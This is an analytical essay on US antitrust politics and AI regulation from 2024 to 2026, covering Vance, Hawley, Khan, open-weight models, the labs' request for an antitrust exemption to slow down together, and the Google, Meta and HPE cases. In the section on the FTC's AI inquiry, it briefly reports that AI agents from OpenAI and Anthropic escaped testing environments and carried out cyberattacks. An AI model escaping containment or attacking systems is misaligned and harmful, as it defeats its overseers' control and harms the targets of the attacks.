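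A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it would not stop a few large ones from using the rules against the next company to grow large. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that "capture" is too kind a word because it suggests that an industry took over rules made by others, whereas he thinks big business creates the regulations in the first place. If he is right, a more independent regulator would not help much, because the problem would already be in the statute.

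Vance's proposals also raise the suspicion of regulatory capture. The Cato Institute had long complained that conservative plans for Big Tech lead to bigger government, and the 2021 brief in which Vance supported treating Google as a public utility is a clear example. Regulators have often protected utilities from new competitors. Under permanent supervision, Google would have had more opportunities to shape its rules than any AI company has gained from a safety law so far.

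### Open models, and where Vance and Hawley part

After Vance's remarks at the hearing, supporters of open models circulated a quote from him, "The solution is open source." VentureBeat could not find it in the hearing, and Vance does not mention open source in the official transcript. The quote comes from a post he wrote on X in March 2024, shortly after he had called for the breakup of Google. He wrote there that one of the biggest risks of AI was that a partisan group would use it to spread left-wing bias, and he named Google's Gemini and ChatGPT as examples. His admirers in the technology industry read this complaint about political bias as a position on competition.

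Open models have an advantage over breakups as a remedy for political slant. Forcing Google to sell Chrome would not change its search results, but a developer who dislikes how an open-weight model answers political questions can download the model, train it further and offer the altered version to others. Most people will never do this and will use whatever their phone or search engine gives them, so the remedy depends on somebody else doing the work and finding users.

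Khan's FTC reached a similar position on competition grounds. In a July 2024 statement, its staff wrote that open-weight models could lower costs and widen choice, because a start-up can build on one without asking a large company for permission. They also cautioned that bad actors can use the models, and that a developer may release its early models openly to attract users and then close the later ones. Support for open models is probably the closest Khan and Vance came to agreement on AI.

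Hawley was worried about bad actors misusing AI models. In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days someone posted a full copy online. Meta could not recall the copies, and anyone who had one could remove its safeguards. That June, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before the release. They warned of fraud, malware and harassment, and complained that Meta had put few protections in place. A few months later the two senators proposed that an independent body license developers of the most advanced models. Reed criticised a similar arrangement in 2024 in answer to Schmitt.

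Hawley's bill of January 2025 went further and would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China and the export of American AI technology there, with severe penalties. These bans are very hard to reconcile with open models, because a company that publishes its model's weights makes them available in China too, and an American who downloads a Chinese model has arguably imported it.

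Neither Gaetz nor Bannon appears to have taken a public position on open-weight models, but Bannon's views on China suggest he would agree with Hawley. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon told a rally in Washington in September 2026 that the United States should "quarantine" its whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted China to get no chips and "no free ride off American technology". An American model that anyone can download would give China free use of that technology.

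Since 2024 the choice has become harder for Vance as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Ergo, was about six months behind and came from Amazon, which Khan had sued. A lead of only three months supports the claim that open models can keep the leading labs under pressure. But an American start-up that wants the strongest open model now has to build on Chinese technology, which Hawley's bill would forbid, and one that wants an American model may end up depending on Big Tech again.

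### The labs' request to slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay that bears on the capture argument. It called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rival labs coordinate it. According to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), he warned that in as little as six months AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

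The labs would need an exemption because antitrust law is especially harsh on agreements between rivals to limit or delay production, and safety is not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

There is a serious case for letting the labs coordinate. Suppose two of them each have a new model that needs three more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors, and an undertested model reaches the public anyway. Both might gladly wait if each could rely on the other, but antitrust law forbids the kind of agreement that would make this possible. Amodei called the result "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Karpf, who opposed giving him any more power, agreed on that point.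 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will delay it at signs of trouble, by choice or because the law obliges them. Competition makes developers less willing to delay. Congress could require them to, but Amodei had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI advances far too quickly for political institutions to keep up.

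Competition between AI companies is part of the danger from AI, which is awkward for Khan's supporters on the right because they count on competition to protect the public.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was not persuaded. Speaking for himself at Georgetown University, he said that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". His argument depends on the combination. If the labs agreed to slow down but anybody could enter the market, newcomers would soon overtake them. If regulation kept newcomers out but the labs still had to compete, customers would at least have a choice among the labs. With both the regulation and the exemption, the labs could slow down without losing business to competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached federal regulators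 as well as Congress and wanted a broad exemption.

A sincere plan would look the same as a self-interested one. A slowdown that leaves out the next developer does little for safety, so someone who honestly feared disaster would also want rules that bind newcomers and an agreement that binds incumbents. Ferguson's observation is consistent with either motive. Karpf's evidence is a little stronger, because Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown tends to preserve companies' relative positions. But the leader also has the most sales to lose by waiting.

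The terms of an antitrust exemption would be a better guide to its risks than the motives behind it. An exemption limited to warnings about ways to break a model's safeguards would carry little risk of a cartel, because labs could share these without agreeing on when to release anything. An agreement on the pace of development would be far more dangerous, particularly if the companies set the pace themselves and no outsider could end the agreement. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The anti-monopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse but proposed their own structure for safety talks between the labs.

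Hawley rejected the antitrust exemption. "Absolutely not," he said on 15 September, according to a Politico report reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). He said he would never consent to letting "three or four" of the most powerful companies in history collude. Baasch, defending the market in March, had counted at least five companies. Cruz agreed with Hawley this time, and added that if the companies were about to destroy the world, they could simply stop. But one company stopping does not make the others stop, as the example of the two labs shows.

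Vance had been less definite a day earlier. He told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared it to a Trojan horse, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). He named no company and did not say what hidden purpose he suspected. He also said that the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to stay ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules. He did not endorse a pause or mention the antitrust exemption in those remarks. Bannon called for tougher limits on AI at the rally the next day and said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", but Curi's account includes no comment from him on the exemption. Gaetz seems to have stayed out of the dispute.

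Of the four, Hawley has the most complete position, because he rejects the antitrust exemption but still wants the rules. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promised another bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents. A law that ordered every developer to wait would not need an antitrust exemption, because companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. But Congress would have to pass it, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI regulation as putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

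## What the second Trump administration kept and what it dropped

The second Trump administration's antitrust enforcers kept Khan's merger guidelines and continued the cases against the largest technology firms. But they were much more willing than she had been to settle merger cases, and on AI the White House mostly wanted to remove regulations that hindered companies.

### Appointees, guidelines and the Little Tech summit

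Trump made Andrew Ferguson chair of the FTC and gave Mark Meador a seat on the commission. He chose Gail Slater to lead the Antitrust Division, and the Senate confirmed her in March 2025 with votes from both parties. When Trump announced her nomination, he wrote that Big Tech had "run wild for years" and had used its market power against the rights of Americans and of Little Tech.

In an interview that March, quoted by the Washington Examiner, Ferguson accepted the name "MAGA antitrust" for his approach. He said he was not "beholden to libertarian ideology about markets", and that a loss of innovation, choice or quality matters even if economists cannot measure it as they measure prices. Vance had made much the same point at RemedyFest. Like Slater, Ferguson thought vigorous enforcement would make regulation unnecessary.

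Both agencies kept the 2023 merger guidelines in February 2025. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, told his staff to continue applying them, and Slater later endorsed the decision, according to *Exit, Stage Antitrust* (2026), the law firm Proskauer's account of her tenure. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, wrote in March 2025 that it would be hard to find another Biden policy still in force in the federal government. Former members of Khan's staff told him they were shocked. He partly credited Khan and Kanter, who had spent years explaining their aims to Republicans.

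Khan and Steve Bannon met at Y Combinator's Little Tech summit in Washington on 2 April 2025. Bannon greeted her with "My girl!" and told her, "We want you back." She replied that everyone was relying on him to keep the fight alive for the populist wing, according to Semafor. Bannon argued that "personnel is policy" and that the choice of Slater and Ferguson showed Trump was serious. Khan was less sure. Trump had just fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and she told reporters that anyone who wants to check monopolists needs a government to do it, Axios reported. She added that talking tough about monopolies was easy, and that what mattered was whether officials acted "when push comes to shove".

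### The lawsuits against the largest technology firms

The administration did act on the lawsuits, but judges have refused to break up any of the companies so far.

Trump's first administration sued Google over its search engine in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally protected a monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In March 2025 Trump's DOJ still wanted Google to end those payments and sell Chrome. But it dropped the Biden administration's proposal to ban Google from investing in other generative AI companies, and asked only that Google notify the government of such investments. Dayen considered this an important change.

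Mehta rejected the sale and the ban on payments in September 2025. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, writes that the judge cited the harm to Google's partners and the competition that search now faces from AI. Vaheesan, who works for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that filed briefs against Google, doubts that AI has made the search monopoly precarious. Google also develops AI models, so some people who leave its search engine for a chatbot will move to another Google product. Mehta's order partly addresses this by forbidding exclusive distribution deals for Google's AI app, Gemini, as well as for search. It also requires Google to share some search data with rivals.

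Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other distributors, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it succeeded by offering a better product. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December.

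The Biden administration had brought the second Google case, over advertising technology. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had coerced publishers by letting them use its advertising exchange only if they also used its software for selling ad space. Trump's DOJ asked her to order a sale. She refused in an opinion made public on 16 September 2026, and instead ordered changes in conduct that limit Google's ability to favour its own services. The department praised the order but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

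The FTC took Meta to trial in April 2025 and lost that November. The judge found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and that the FTC had not shown Meta still held a monopoly. Ferguson's FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case. Its argument depends on there being a separate market for keeping up with friends and family. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that friends now supply less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's. That could mean the market has almost disappeared, or that Meta can fill its feeds with other material because users who want to see their friends' posts have nowhere else to go.

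Counting this defeat, the agencies are "0-3" in trying to break up large technology firms, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Apple and Amazon are still to come. At the end of November, *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gave 29 March 2027 as the starting date for Khan's monopoly case against Amazon. On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states also accused Amazon of manipulating how it priced ads on its site and secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

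### Mergers and the removal of Gail Slater

In January 2025, before Slater's confirmation, Trump's Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. Mike Davis, an anti-monopoly advocate and conservative lawyer close to Trump, welcomed the suit. HPE's advisers then hired him. When Slater remained sceptical of the company's arguments, Davis and a colleague appealed to her superiors, who overruled her, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026). The department settled in late June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE kept Juniper but agreed to sell a smaller networking business and license some of its technology.

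The department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, fired two of Slater's deputies during the dispute. One of them, Roger Alford, attacked "MAGA-In-Name-Only lobbyists" in an August 2025 speech and said that Mizelle and another senior official had "perverted justice". Several states asked to intervene in the court's review of whether the settlement served the public interest, which a Watergate-era law requires. The review was still under way in February 2026.

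Other large deals went through with less trouble. In November 2025 the DOJ approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz, while its lawyers were asking Brinkema to order a partial breakup of Google. In January 2026 the two largest American residential real estate brokerages, Compass and Anywhere, completed a merger they had expected to take most of the year. According to Bloomberg Government's sources, Davis had persuaded senior officials to ignore a recommendation for an in-depth review.

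The law firm Dechert counted 16 major merger investigations that the two agencies concluded in 2025, compared with 27 in the first year of Trump's first term. Outside the pandemic, this was the lowest number in 15 years. Companies may have proposed fewer troubling deals, so the fall does not prove that enforcers had become more lenient. Hoffman (2026), in *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump’s Washington is wide open for mergers*, notes that the European Union also came close to a record low. The return of settlements is better evidence of leniency, since half of the 16 investigations ended in one, whereas Biden's enforcers had distrusted promises to sell off parts of a business.

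Slater left on 12 February 2026, after a call from the White House personnel office. Officials told CBS News that she had undermined pending cases, disobeyed requests from her superiors and broken travel rules on a trip to a conference in Paris (*Trump officials oust Abigail Slater as DOJ's antitrust chief, sources say*). Davis, who had recommended her for the job, had complained about her to Trump in person, and he wrote "Good riddance" when she left.

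Davis denied that he had removed an obstacle for his clients. He said they would have been better off if Slater had stayed, because her "erratic" decisions had been easy to appeal. He described Assefi, who took over as acting chief, as better liked, "much more aggressive" and therefore harder to overrule. Some evidence supports him. People familiar with the division complained to the Washington Examiner that it had filed no new civil monopoly suits or merger challenges under Slater, and Assefi had backed both the original suit against HPE and the merger guidelines. But officials have less reason to start new cases when their superiors keep overruling them, and Davis was among those asking Slater's superiors to overrule her. Bloomberg Government's sources put his fees as high as hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. He denies offering anyone a way to bypass her.

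Vance's part in Slater's removal is unclear. He knew about the tensions, according to CBS News, and Hoffman reported that Vance had used his political capital elsewhere and stayed out of the fights over mergers. Neither report describes him pressing for her removal or trying to prevent it. "I think we all thought Vance would be more influential," said Tim Cornell, an antitrust lawyer who advises merging companies.

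### AI policy

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to seek to change or cancel past orders that had that effect. In December 2025 the FTC accordingly cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a start-up whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order concerned deception by a small company, so cancelling it neither helped nor hindered a monopoly. But Douglas Farrar, who had worked at the FTC under Biden, thought Trump was turning the agency into "a concierge for AI companies consolidating the space".

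A year later the FTC was itself investigating leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it had begun that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency sent each of them a document demand of more than 50 pages on 14 October, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also planned to make executives testify.

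The investigation relies on the FTC's power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, not on antitrust law. It could show that a company misled customers about its product's safety and lead to an order to change its conduct. It does not address whether Amazon, Microsoft and Google have too much influence over AI developers, which Khan's staff had studied. But Khan's FTC had also opened a consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI, in July 2023.

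Ferguson also became a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump set up in October 2026 to oversee AI policy. Vance is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). That gives two critics of Big Tech a say in how the government treats AI companies, although the group's early work concerned safety incidents. In response to Anthropic's disclosures, the group announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage.

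### From breakups to the harms of AI

By November 2025 the friendship Khan and Bannon had shown at the Little Tech summit had ended. Khan was helping run the transition of New York's left-wing mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani, and Bannon wanted the Department of Homeland Security to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* reported that the populists who wanted to break up Big Tech were losing momentum as Trump embraced AI. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, said some White House staff shared his worries about market power and addictive products for children, but the people Trump listened to on AI did not.

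The populist right had meanwhile found new causes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, after Hawley and Bannon opposed the moratorium. Trump tried again that December with an executive order directing the DOJ to challenge such laws in court. Hawley's and Bannon's position does not follow from the argument about regulatory capture, since fifty different sets of state rules should favour incumbents even more than one national set.

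Hawley came to focus mainly on jobs and children. In the autumn of 2025, he and Democratic senators proposed bills to make companies report layoffs caused by AI and to ban AI companions for minors. In June 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that the country could not leave decisions about AI to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto", a passage reprinted in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). That October he and Richard Blumenthal asked Google to explain its marketing to children in classrooms. *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (Raw Story, 2026), citing Politico, described his campaign as clashing with Trump's hands-off approach.

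Hawley went further in November 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections. He urged Senate Republicans to pass a moratorium on data centres in the six weeks before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). His February bill would have made data centres supply their own power so that households did not pay for it. Matt Hasan, an economist, agreed that the cost to households was a real problem but called a national moratorium "blunt" and costly. A moratorium might also protect the companies Hawley wants to weaken, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft already own many data centres, while a new rival would have to build its own.

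Bannon is as hostile to the companies as Hawley but has different priorities. At the September 2026 rally, Curi reported, he put his AI quarantine against China ahead of regulation at home. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who shared the stage, wanted a treaty with Beijing. Neither Bannon's demands at the rally nor Hawley's moratorium would break up a company.

### Three explanations

Hoffman's reporting supports the view that a real anti-monopoly faction lost an internal fight. She wrote that the White House's business-friendly approach had "won out over populists" such as Slater, Vance and Bannon. Will Upton, a Treasury official in Trump's first administration, called Slater's removal "catastrophic" in a private chat with other populists, so the remark is hard to dismiss as a performance for voters. Alford, too, lost his job in the dispute over HPE. The faction's defeat explains well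 what happened to mergers at the DOJ, but it explains less about Vance, who had more power than anyone else in the faction and seems to have used little of it.

Hoffman herself leaned towards a simpler explanation, that the campaign against Big Tech "was never real" as economic policy. Ben Smith argued in Semafor in February 2026 that Trump's interest in antitrust was "always, and only, about unfettered speech on the internet". Many people around Trump had lost social media accounts, and antitrust was a useful threat against the companies that had removed them. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Meta and YouTube stopped trying to control political speech. Officials told Smith that the problem was largely solved. Techdirt's *Just A Reminder* (2024), published in July, days after Trump chose Vance as his running mate, had already argued that Republicans wanted leverage over content moderation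 and would not follow through on antitrust. It also warned journalists against presenting Vance as a serious reformer.

That prediction has held up well for the White House. On 11 February 2026, the day before Slater left, Ferguson announced a letter to Apple's chief executive about allegations that Apple News favoured left-wing outlets, so the interest in using antitrust enforcers to check political bias had clearly survived. But the word "only" goes too far, because Ferguson's FTC appealed its loss to Meta after Meta had relaxed its moderation, and its new suit against Amazon concerns advertising prices. Hawley has also become more hostile to technology companies since the platforms changed their policies.

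In what Littlejohn called the charitable reading, the White House changed its position because AI was so new and disruptive that officials felt they had to pause and rethink technology regulation. The race with China gave them another reason to favour large American companies. This fits the Action Plan and the weaker demand about Google's AI investments, which the DOJ made before Slater took office. In October 2026, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) described Trump and the AI industry as partners in an enormous bet. But the race with China cannot explain why officials allowed a merger of estate agents. The administration also did not return to antitrust when AI safety incidents made it tougher on AI companies.

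None of the three explains why the lawsuits survived. Proskauer's lawyers attribute their survival to the years and the large sums of money the government had already spent on them. Abandoning a case it had won, as it had against Google, would also have been embarrassing. The failure to break up Google and Meta is weak evidence about the administration's sincerity, because its lawyers asked for breakups and the judges refused.
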